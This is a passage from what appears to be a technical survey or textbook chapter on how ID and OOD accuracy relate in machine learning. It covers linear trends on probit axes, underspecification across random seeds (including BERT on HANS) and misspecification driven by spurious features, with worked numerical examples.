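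Miller and colleagues also found three exceptions among their own datasets. On Camelyon17, networks with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. Random variation between training runs did not explain the scatter, since R² was 0.40 for single runs and 0.39 for averages over ten seeds. Similarity among the test images may explain part of the scatter. In a simulation with CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and airplanes, the researchers kept the test set size constant but varied the number of original images from which they made altered copies. R² was 0.66 with very few originals and 0.94 with many.

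One exception came from the way the ID test set was made. In an early version of iWildCam, its makers divided the images from each camera at random between training and ID testing. Camera traps take photographs in bursts, so nearly identical frames ended up in both sets. Fine-tuned networks then all had high ID scores while their OOD scores varied widely, which gave a nearly vertical line. A later version divided the images by date, and the rising line appeared. The other exception was some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, with random pixel noise among the worst.

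### Deriving the line, and what breaks it

The model with two round clouds of points, used earlier to justify the probit scale, also shows what breaks the line. The shift now moves the class centres from ±μ to ±(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a direction of length 1, and changes the noise from σ to γσ. Substituting the new centre and noise into the accuracy formula for a linear classifier with weights θ gives an OOD probit of

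θ·(αμ + βΔ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

The ID probit is θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖), so this separates into two terms:

OOD probit = (α/γ) × ID probit + (β/(γσ)) × cos(θ, Δ)

The first term is the straight line from before. The second depends on the classifier's alignment with Δ, the direction in which the centres moved. If the alignment is the same for all classifiers, the line moves up or down but keeps its slope. The table shows three invented classifiers with ID accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95%, for α/γ = 0.7.

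| Second term for each classifier | OOD accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 72.2%, 81.5%, 87.5% | Rising line |
| −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | 61.4%, 72.5%, 80.3% | Rising line, lower down |
| 0, −0.4, −0.8 | 72.2%, 69.0%, 63.7% | Falling line |

In the last row, the classifiers with better ID accuracy also rely more on a direction that hurts accuracy after the shift. Two classifiers with equal ID accuracy but different alignments would lie one above the other, as in underspecification.

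The direction of a shift can matter far more than its length. Miller and colleagues simulated a shift in a random direction Δ in 100,000 dimensions, with σ = 0.032 and β = 0.5. The typical deviation from the line was about 0.05 probits, or roughly one percentage point for a classifier with 90% ID accuracy. They also simulated a shift only 3% as long but aimed directly against one classifier, which lowered that classifier's OOD accuracy by 0.47 probits. If its ID accuracy were 90%, its OOD accuracy would fall from 81.5% to 66.4%.

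The linear relationship also fails if the noise changes shape. In another of their simulations, the ID data had variance 1/2 in 490 directions and 1/200 in the other ten, and the shift added 1/8 to the variance in every direction. A classifier that uses only the 490 noisy directions keeps 89% of its probit, while one that uses only the ten quiet directions keeps 20%, because the added variance there is 25 times the original.

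This suggested an explanation for the pixel noise result on CIFAR-10. Ordinary images vary much more in some directions than in others, while independent pixel noise is equally strong in all of them. When Miller and colleagues replaced it with noise that varied in the same way as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the model is at least partly right, although it cannot predict whether a new pair of datasets will produce a line.

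### Why different models share a line

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) start from two measurable properties rather than from bell curves.

The first property, which they call dominance, is that a more accurate model rarely mislabels an image that a less accurate one labels correctly. For each pair among 66 of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had tested, they measured the share of images that only the less accurate model labelled correctly. It was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of them. If two models with accuracies of 60% and 80% made their mistakes independently, the share would be 12%.

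The second property concerns the shift. For any three models, the images fall into eight groups according to which of the models label them correctly. The images that all three get right, or all three get wrong, can be ignored, because a change in their number moves all three points up or down together. Each of the other six groups should be about as common in the new data as in the old. A group that made up a share p of the ImageNet images made up between 0.69p − 0.005 and 1.38p + 0.008 of ImageNet v2.

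To see how the two properties produce a line, suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every image that the weaker ones do. The middle model also gets right a group of images that the weakest gets wrong, which makes up 10% of the ID data, and the best model adds another group of the same size. If each group makes up 12% of the OOD data, OOD accuracy also rises in two equal steps, and the three points lie exactly on a line. If their shares change by different factors, the middle point moves off the line.

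Mania and Sra use two constructed examples to show that neither dominance nor a limit on the shift is enough alone. If the models are perfectly ordered but the shift is unrestricted, the first group can grow to 40% and the second can vanish, giving OOD accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90%. If the shift stays within the limits measured for ImageNet but the models err independently, the OOD accuracies can be 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which reverses the order of the two weaker models. Dominance rules out models with very different strengths, and the limit on the shift rules out new data in which the images that separate good models from mediocre ones become much more common or rare. When both hold at realistic values, these three models are at most 4.2 points from the best-fitting line.

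The falling line for cows and camels in the first section mainly violates the second property. If errors from the two cues are independent, shape is right and background is wrong on 7.5% of the ID images, which is still within the range measured for pairs of ImageNet models. In the OOD data, this share is 67.5%, far above the 11% that the ImageNet limits would allow.

As Mania and Sra state them, the two properties are sufficient for a line but not necessary. Some of the rarer groups grew so much between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 that the general bound is of little use, yet the fit is nearly perfect. Their account also does not explain why trained models are so similar. Dominance is still worth checking because doing so requires only ID labels, whereas checking the limits on the shift requires labelled OOD data.

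### Near-ties and the top of the line

Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) report a much looser relation in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Their benchmark, OoD-ViT-NAS, contains 3,000 designs of vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They took 1,000 designs from each of three large networks, and each design reuses part of its large network's trained weights. They compared the designs' ranking on ImageNet with their rankings on eight shifted datasets using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of designs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

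The rank correlation was strongest on ImageNet-P, which contains mild distortions of ImageNet photographs, and relatively low on the other seven datasets. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker shift in ImageNet-P. They conclude that ID accuracy may not be a very good indicator of OOD accuracy. One of the seven, ImageNet-O, measures OOD detection, so its result is not direct evidence about OOD accuracy.

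These results do not contradict the straight lines in the earlier studies, because the designs, like the methods tested on Spawrious, cover only a narrow range of ID accuracy. The range within the three families of designs is 1.06, 2.25 and 0.56 percentage points, whereas the ImageNet models in the study by Recht and colleagues ranged from 21% to 83%. Even with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the 95% confidence interval at 80% accuracy is about ±0.35 points.

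But noise in ID accuracy cannot fully explain these results. On ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated images chosen because they are hard for classifiers, the family whose ID accuracy varied by 1.06 points varied by 9.79 points in OOD accuracy. The designs with the best ID accuracy for their size also generally did not have the best OOD accuracy. When candidates differ by only about a point in ID accuracy, a developer should compare them on OOD data, even if OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy over a wider range.

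For larger differences, improving ID accuracy through a better architecture, longer training or more data from the same source is a sound strategy where a rising line has been found. The main risk is that the newest and most accurate models, which developers are most likely to use, don't follow the line. A developer can check this simply by fitting the line without the best model and seeing whether it predicts that model's OOD accuracy.

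The check should use probits. The best CIFAR-10 model in the table from Recht and colleagues scored 98.4% on the old images and 95.5% on the new ones. Their percentage formula predicts 93.6% on the new images, which makes the model look unusually robust. A probit line through the other six CIFAR-10 models in the table predicts 95.5%, which matches the model's actual accuracy.

Miller and colleagues' most accurate CIFAR-10 models are a less clear case, because they were above the line on CIFAR-10.1 but below it on CIFAR-10.2. Those models had also learned from extra unlabelled images, so either the extra data or a bend in the line could explain this. Each test set has only about 2,000 images, so an accuracy of 95.5% is uncertain by about one point either way, which is too much to detect a slight bend from a single model.

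## Underspecification: when equal ID accuracy hides different OOD accuracy

When models fall on a vertical line, a developer cannot pick the best one by ID accuracy. In the cow and camel example, the line was vertical when shape and background were equally reliable in the training data, so a model could lower the training loss equally well by using either one.

### Two features that agree throughout training

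In a simple case, two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every ID example, and the target y equals x₁. A linear model predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, so every model with a + b = 1 has zero ID error. In the OOD data, y still equals x₁, but x₂ = x₁ + u, where u is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The predictions of these models are now off by b·u, so their mean squared error is b², which is 0 for a model that uses only x₁ and 1 for a model that uses only x₂.

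Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. Because the two features are equal in training, every step changes a and b by the same amount, and the difference a − b keeps its starting value. The starting weights, which normally depend on the random seed, therefore determine the OOD error:

| Starting a, b | Final a, b | ID error | OOD error |
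|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, −0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |

The model's design also affects OOD error. If the model receives 3x₂ instead of x₂ and both weights start at zero, the second feature supplies 90% of the prediction after training, and the OOD error is 0.81. More training data from the same source would not change any of this, because the features would agree on the new examples too.

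### From the definition to trained models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out ID data. They contrast this with structural failures, in which the best ID model has to use a spurious feature. We expect every retrained copy of a model to have the same defect in a structural failure, whereas copies from an underspecified pipeline have different defects, and some copies may be fine.

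One of their examples is the standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which is 30% for the first pair and 5% for the second.

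A case from genetics closely resembles the example with two equal features. Polygenic scores predict a trait from many genetic variants, usually with a linear model. Neighbouring variants tend to occur together, so researchers group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure, choosing different variants from the clusters each time. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

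D'Amour's group also analysed a simple neural network mathematically. Its first layer has fixed random weights W, and training adjusts only the second layer. When the network has more hidden units than there are training examples, many choices of second layer fit the data perfectly, and they used the one with the smallest weights. As the network, the data and the number of input dimensions grow together, two independent draws of W give the same ID error, but the functions differ nearly as much as that error allows. They then added one small constant vector to every test input, chosen to increase the error of the network with a particular draw W₀. This roughly tripled that network's error but barely changed the error of a network with an independent draw.

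This analysis proves that equal ID error can hide very different weaknesses, but its shift is adversarial, like the one Miller and colleagues aimed at a single classifier. A new hospital or camera is not chosen to hurt one particular network, so the experiments with image classifiers are better evidence about practice. D'Amour's group trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

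| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy among ResNet-50 copies is more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ImageNet. ID accuracy was little help in finding the better copies, since for each corruption the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on that corruption included zero. However, the average drop in accuracy is much larger than the spread. A copy two standard deviations above the mean would still get only about 25% of the pixelated images right, so most of the lost accuracy is common to all seeds and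 must have a cause other than underspecification, which explains only the differences between copies.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known vertical line comes from natural language processing. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs.

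They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implied" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. It usually works on MNLI, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On HANS pairs where this shortcut gives the right answer, all the models scored between 93% and 98%. Where it gives the wrong answer, they scored between 5% and 55%, and on pairs with subject and object swapped, between 0% and 66%. Random guessing would give 50%, so some models almost always followed the shortcut and others often resisted it, but none had mastered the grammar.

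The models' accuracy varied much less on the rest of HANS. A second shortcut treats any unbroken stretch of the first sentence as implied, and no model scored above 14% on the examples where this gives the wrong answer. A third treats any complete clause in the first sentence as implied, and the highest score on the examples where this fails was 24%. The same 100 models can therefore form a tall vertical line on one OOD test and a short one near the bottom of the plot on another.

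McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights can improve, and that training is about equally likely to end in any of them. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did relatively well on the word-overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

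All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT. D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pretraining seed, fine-tuning each of five newly pretrained BERTs twenty times. The pretraining seed also clearly affected HANS accuracy. Across their 100 models, the rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, so choosing the model with the highest MNLI accuracy would have been close to choosing at random with respect to HANS accuracy.

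### How large the effect is elsewhere

Natural shifts often produce less variation between seeds than tests built around a shortcut. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) introduced ten datasets, including Camelyon17 and iWildCam, and repeated ordinary training at least three times on each. Across eight of the datasets, they report an average standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points OOD and 2.0 points ID, which they consider comparable. The spread was larger OOD on four of the eight, smaller on three and the same on one. With as few as three runs per dataset, each standard deviation is a rough estimate.

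Koh and colleagues left out Amazon reviews and CivilComments, a set of online comments, because their OOD scores are computed on a smaller part of the test data and naturally vary more. On CivilComments, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for accuracy on the worst demographic group. Group size is a reasonable explanation for the larger spread, but we would also expect it if the models relied to different degrees on a cue that fails for that group.

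They suggest two reasons why their results differ from the earlier ones. WILDS supplies training data from several sources, and they used a separate OOD validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Both add information that could rule out some bad solutions. The difference in test sets probably matters too. The wide spread on HANS came from pairs where a shortcut and the correct rule give different answers, while a new hospital's images are likely to include many for which all the candidate features still give the same answer.

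*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) measured the effect more precisely by separating real differences between networks from chance variation due to the choice of test examples. Across 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different seeds, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ImageNet, 0.071 on ImageNet v2 and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. The variance on each of the three clearly shifted test sets was at least six times that on ImageNet v2. So the extra variation under shift is real, but on ImageNet-Sketch the best and worst of 50 networks differ by only about one point. Jordan does not know what causes the extra variation.

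The effect also occurs in probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, for example to estimate whether its answer is correct. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that the variation between seeds grows with the size of the shift, while the overall performance loss looks the same for every seed. For one probe tested on a different task, averaging over three datasets cut the standard deviation of its score from 0.10 to 0.05. Conclusions about a training method can therefore be fairly stable even when the behaviour of individual trained models varies.

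### Clouds

Teney and colleagues attribute the width of a cloud to local minima of varying quality, and Jordan's results show that training can produce such variation. The true ID accuracies of Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks had a standard deviation of 0.52 points after four epochs of training, but only 0.033 points after 64. Fine-tuning the larger version of BERT on a small dataset of paraphrases gave a standard deviation of 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller version. A plot of the large BERTs would therefore be much wider along the ID axis than a plot of fully trained CIFAR-10 networks.

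The cloud fits the definition of underspecification less well than the vertical line does, because D'Amour's group require the models to have about equal ID accuracy. Models in a cloud differ in ID accuracy, but the differences predict little about OOD accuracy. A cloud can also arise without local minima, when a rising and a falling trend overlap. Retraining one model with new seeds helps to separate these explanations, because if local minima are the cause, the retrained models should spread along both axes.

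### Is the ID test just too easy?

In most of the vertical lines that Wenzel and colleagues found, ID accuracy was close to 100%. A simpler explanation may therefore be that some networks are better on both datasets, but the ID test is too easy to show the difference. A rising line can look vertical near the top of the scale. For example, if the OOD probit is 0.7 times the ID probit minus 1.5, two networks with ID accuracies of 99.5% and 99.9% have OOD accuracies of about 62% and 75%. On a plot in plain percentages, one would be almost directly above the other.

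Wenzel and colleagues reply that, if this were right, OOD accuracy should depend heavily on the architecture and on how well the network did in pretraining. The same networks should rank highest for every pair of datasets, but the order seems largely random from one pair to the next. This is good evidence against a single ranking of networks by general quality. It is weaker evidence against a ranking that differs by task, since one network could be truly better at sketches and another at car seats, and the ID tests could be too easy to show either difference.

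The BERT and ImageNet experiments answer the objection more directly because their ID accuracies, about 84% on MNLI and 76% for ResNet-50, leave plenty of room for better models to score higher. For a plot with ID accuracies near 100%, a larger ID test set and probit axes can show whether the line is vertical. Even then, it may be a small part of a downward-sloping line if the plot leaves out models with lower ID accuracy.

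### Finding several readings of one dataset

Training with different seeds may not find every solution that fits the training data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, made image collages of four tiles, each from a different collection: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and vehicles (CIFAR-10). In the training data, each tile alone is enough to determine the label. Each of the four test sets keeps one tile informative and randomises the other three.

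Eight networks trained in the ordinary way from different starting weights all used only the handwritten digits. The best scored 99.8% when the digits were informative and about 50%, or chance, in the other three tests. Retraining with new seeds would therefore have shown no spread in OOD accuracy, although the data allow at least four solutions. The networks all learned the digits because they tend to learn simple features, and the digits are by far the easiest tile to learn.

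To find the other solutions, they trained several networks together and penalised similarity between their input gradients. An input gradient shows which small changes to an image would most affect a network's output, so networks with perpendicular gradients respond to different features. This penalty alone mostly led networks to rely on different isolated pixels. A second penalty discouraged sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural images. With both penalties and some further fine-tuning, the best of eight networks on each test set reached these accuracies:

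| Informative tile | Ordinary training | With both penalties | Trained on that test's own kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothes | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicles | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad define the degree of underspecification as the share of all possible models that belong to the largest set in which every model has low training and validation errors and any two models disagree on almost all OOD inputs. Taken literally, the disagreement condition allows only two models in a two-class task, because a third would have to agree with one of the others on each input. Their method replaces this condition with the weaker requirement of perpendicular gradients, and they propose the number of networks that can be trained this way as a practical measure of underspecification.

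They also applied the method to Camelyon17, retraining only the last layer of an existing network. Ordinary training gave an OOD accuracy of 68.4%, with hardly any variation between seeds. With both penalties, the best of twelve classifiers averaged 81.6%. So the network had already learned features that work better at the new hospital, but ordinary training of the last layer did not use them. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, the gains were small. All these figures assume that someone can identify the best model, which is not possible using the ID data.

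### Confirming the diagnosis

A vertical pattern in a plot of different architectures is only a first sign of underspecification. After retraining one model with new seeds, a developer should check that the ID accuracies are nearly equal and that their small differences do not predict OOD accuracy. Where possible, the developer should also vary the pretraining seed. The collages show that a lack of spread does not rule out underspecification.

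The next step is to compare the spread with sampling error. Jordan's method does this by counting how often each image is misclassified. If εᵢ is the share of runs that mislabel image i, and errors on different images are independent across runs, chance alone gives the test accuracy a variance of Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)/n² on n images. Any excess reflects real differences between the networks:

real variance = n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)/n²)

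For the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 64 epochs, the observed standard deviation in accuracy was 0.149 points. Chance alone predicts 0.145, and subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. At the networks' accuracy of 94.4%, the usual binomial formula gives 0.23 points, which is too high because the networks are all tested on the same images and nearly always agree on the easy ones. The real spread can therefore be smaller than the error bars on the individual accuracies suggest.

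With small groups of test images, it is easy to make the opposite mistake and read chance variation as a real difference between models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions, and the copies' accuracies varied more within some skin types than over the whole test set. To see whether chance could explain this, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and measured the spread in the resulting groups. For type II, with 437 images, 29% of shuffles gave at least as much variation as the real group, so the spread could easily be noise. For type IV, with 798 images, only 3% did.

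Seed variation also matters when comparing methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds it to a statistical framework for medical imaging and finds that it raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. Suppose sampling error gives the difference in accuracy between two models a standard error of 0.5 points, so a gap of 1 point is significant at the 5% level. If new seeds also shift each model's accuracy by a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error becomes √(0.25 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, and the gap has to be about 3 points to be significant evidence of a difference between the methods.

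The last step is to test the models on inputs where the candidate features disagree, such as the collages and the HANS pairs on which the shortcuts fail. D'Amour's group did this with hospital records, using 15 models that predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with five seeds for each of three network designs. Their ID scores ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6, where higher is better. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from blood tests, but when a test is done and which others are ordered with it partly depend on hospital routine. The researchers therefore shifted the recorded times and removed the blood tests that were not directly relevant. Scores on the altered records were lower and more spread out. When two models differed only in their seed, the alterations mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times.

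This shows that the models relied on hospital routine to different degrees, but not that they could predict ID data as well without it. A developer can test this by removing the suspect feature and retraining. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without the time of day did just as well on ID data, as we would expect if the time of day was one of several interchangeable clues. If the ID score had fallen, the feature would have been improving predictions on the training hospitals' own data, and ERM would favour models that use it.

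## Misspecification: why higher ID accuracy can lower OOD accuracy

When a feature improves predictions on the ID data but is unreliable in the OOD data, the models with the best ID accuracy can have the worst OOD accuracy. In the cow and camel example, where each model classified a certain share of images by their background, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. A regression model with two features can instead combine both on every example, and we can calculate which combination ERM produces.

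### Two noisy features

Suppose that the target is y = x₁ + e, where x₁ is a robust feature and e is noise with mean 0 and variance s². The spurious feature is x₂ = y + a·n, where n is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise level a differs between the ID and OOD data, so x₂ can be a precise measurement of y in one and a poor one in the other. A model that puts weight w on x₂ and 1 − w on x₁ makes the error

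prediction − y = w·a·n − (1 − w)·e

The two noises are independent, so the mean squared error, or risk, is

risk = (1 − w)²s² + w²a²

The first term comes from the noise in the robust feature and the second from the noise in the spurious one. The risk is lowest at w = s²/(s² + a²). An ordinary linear regression with unconstrained weights has the same solution, so requiring the weights to add up to 1 does not raise the minimum risk. The regression by Arjovsky and colleagues in the first section is the case a² = 1.

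Now let s² = 1, with a² = 0.25 in the ID data and a² = 4 in the OOD data.

| Weight w on x₂ | ID risk | OOD risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.2125 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.2125 | 3.25 |

With enough ID data, ERM picks w = 0.8, which cuts the ID risk from 1 to 0.2. On the OOD data the same model has a risk of 2.6, while a model that ignores x₂ has a risk of 1.

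How much noisier does x₂ have to become before using it does harm? The OOD risk exceeds s², the risk of ignoring x₂, when w·a² > (2 − w)·s². Putting in the weight that ERM chose on the ID data turns this into

OOD a² > s² + 2·(ID a²)

The threshold here is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the OOD a² is 0.25 or less, every increase in w up to 0.8 improves both risks, which is positive transfer. Between 0.25 and 1.5, the ERM model still beats one that ignores x₂, but it relies on x₂ too heavily. For example, when the OOD a² is 1, its OOD risk is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for a model with w = 0.5. Above 1.5, removing x₂ would give a lower OOD risk. The threshold also rises with s², so when the robust feature is poor, the spurious feature has to deteriorate further before it does harm.

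This is not strictly a covariate shift, because the best prediction for a given input changes. When x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the best guess for y is 0.8 in the ID data and 0.2 in the OOD data. Teney and colleagues define OOD data by covariate shift, but their theoretical example has the same form as this one. Image data can fit both descriptions, because the full image may determine the label in both distributions while the few features a network has learned to extract predict it differently in each.

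### A rise, then a fall

As w increases, OOD performance in the table first improves and then gets worse. Raising w from 0 to 0.2 lowers both risks, because averaging two noisy measurements helps even when one is much noisier than the other. Between 0.2 and 0.8, ID risk keeps falling but OOD risk rises. A plot of models from the whole range would have a rising branch and a falling branch, and a single correlation coefficient would not describe either. A researcher whose models all had weights below 0.2 would report positive transfer on the same pair of datasets.

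Developers usually keep the models closest to the ID optimum, where small differences in ID risk can accompany large differences in OOD risk. The ID risk there is 0.2 + 1.25·(w − 0.8)², so it hardly changes for small steps away from w = 0.8, while the OOD risk changes at a rate of 6 per unit of w. Going from w = 0.8 to w = 0.7 adds only 0.0125 to the ID risk but lowers the OOD risk by 0.55. A step of 0.01 in the same direction adds about 0.0001 to the ID risk and lowers the OOD risk by 0.06.

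If a researcher keeps only the models whose ID risk is within 0.0125 of the best, the remaining models have weights from 0.7 to 0.9 and OOD risks from 2.05 to 3.25, so the points form what looks like a vertical line. This is still misspecification, though it could easily be mistaken for underspecification. In the underspecified example with two identical features, the ID data gave no reason to prefer one weight over another, whereas here ID risk is lowest at 0.8, and more ID data would bring the models closer to that weight.

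The developer in this example can get a large OOD gain for a tiny ID loss, but cannot tell from the ID data whether to raise or lower the weight. Weights of 0.7 and 0.9 have exactly the same ID risk, but one performs much better OOD.

### Adding one more spurious feature

Teney and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of features. In their setting, the target is a weighted sum of robust features plus noise, with the same weights in both distributions. Each spurious feature equals the target plus its own noise, which is multiplied by a factor α that differs between the ID and OOD data. They fit a linear regression to the ID data using some of these features. Adding one more spurious feature and refitting lowers the regression's ID loss, and it raises the OOD loss if α² for the new feature changes enough between the two distributions.

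To prove the second part, they split the OOD loss in two. One part is the loss that remains with the best possible coefficients for the OOD data. A new feature lowers this part, since extra information can only help a regression refit to the OOD data. The other part is the additional loss from using the ID coefficients, and it contains a term that grows with the square of the change in α². A change is "sufficiently large" if this term outweighs the other effects of adding the feature.

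The two-feature example fits this account. Adding x₂ lowers the first part of the OOD loss from 1 to 0.8 and raises the second from 0 to 1.8, which gives the total of 2.6. The condition becomes

|OOD a² − ID a²| > s² + ID a²

so a² has to change by more than 1.25, which gives the threshold of 1.5 again. The absolute value suggests that a change in either direction could do harm, but in this example a drop in noise can never be large enough, because a² cannot fall below zero.

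The formulas given here follow the theorem's proof. They differ slightly from the displayed statement of the theorem, which subtracts the losses in the wrong order and uses coefficients refitted to the OOD data.

Teney and colleagues do not rely much on this theorem. They call the theoretical possibility of an inverse correlation "quite obvious" and consider whether it occurs in real data the important question. They told reviewers that they deliberately used only linear models, because complicated behaviour from a very flexible model would be less surprising. The theorem compares a regression with and without one feature, and does not show how often real datasets meet its condition.

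A feature can also help on ID data without measuring the target directly. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies a spurious feature that predicts the label only because it is correlated with the robust feature. In experiments on CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks, models relied more on the spurious feature and had lower ID test loss when that feature was easier to learn. For OOD data in which the two features are independent, the paper proves a lower bound on the loss that rises with the model's reliance on the spurious feature. The bound rules out models that combine heavy reliance with a very low OOD loss, but it doesn't prove that the loss rises whenever reliance does.

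The same paper considers regularisation, a penalty on large weights that developers often tune for the best ID score. At the penalty strength that gives the lowest ID loss, the model still relies on the spurious feature, so tuning the penalty on ID data doesn't remove that reliance.

### Why training uses features it does not need

In the two-feature regression, ERM uses x₂ only because x₁ is noisy. If s² were 0, the best weight on x₂ would also be 0. But networks use the background even in clear photographs of cows, where the cow's shape is enough to identify it. One existing explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency to rely on simple features, as networks did with the image collages. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for causes that remain even when the robust feature is as simple as the spurious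 one.

The researchers studied only tasks where ignoring the spurious feature should be easy. The robust features determine the label completely and have the same distribution everywhere. The spurious feature takes only two values in training, and within each class it is independent of the robust features. The model also receives the two kinds of feature as separate inputs, so it doesn't have to disentangle them. In one such task, a linear classifier separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9 using the digit features and an extra input that represents a background colour. As the researchers strengthened the correlation between colour and label in the training data, accuracy on test data with the reverse correlation fell steadily.

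This result is puzzling at first because the experiment used a max-margin classifier, which should ignore the background. Such a classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its correct label. Suppose every cow has a shape score of 1, and the background counts as +1 for grass and −1 for sand. With weight u on shape and v on background, a cow on grass scores u + v and a cow on sand scores u − v. (The signs are reversed for camels.) Both scores must be at least 1, so any reliance on the background requires a larger u, and the smallest weights are u = 1 and v = 0, however rare cows on sand are.

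Nagarajan and colleagues identify two properties of real training that change this outcome, one of which they call a geometric skew. On real images, the weights of a max-margin classifier grow with the number of training examples, probably because a larger sample contains more of the rare, difficult cases. A small group of cows on sand will therefore tend to lack the hardest cases found among the many cows on grass.

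To see the effect, suppose that the hardest cow on grass has a shape score of 0.5 and the hardest cow on sand has a shape score of 2. A classifier that uses shape alone needs u = 2. One that uses both features has to satisfy

0.5u + v ≥ 1 and 2u − v ≥ 1

The smallest weights that do so are u = 0.8 and v = 0.6. Their length, √(u² + v²), is 1, compared with 2 for shape alone, so the max-margin classifier uses the background even though shape would have been enough. A cow on sand with a shape score of 0.5 then gets a total score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier labels it a camel.

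Their theorem puts bounds on v in terms of k, the length of the weights needed to classify the minority group by robust features alone, divided by the length needed for the whole training set:

1 − 2√k ≤ v ≤ 1/k − 1

In the example, k is 0.25, and the bounds of 0 and 3 are too loose to be of much use. They become informative at extreme values of k. With k = 0.01, the background weight is at least 0.8. When the minority group is as hard to classify as the whole dataset, k is 1 and the weight cannot be positive, so the classifier does not follow the correlation in the training data.

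The other property is a statistical skew, which arises because training stops after a finite time. In the example where the cows all have a shape score of 1, suppose 90% of the animals stand on their usual background. The max-margin solution still has v = 0, but gradient descent approaches it extremely slowly. The first steps raise v by about 0.8 for every increase of 1 in u, because the background agrees with the label on 90% of the examples and disagrees on 10%. Later steps are tiny because the loss is already small on every example.

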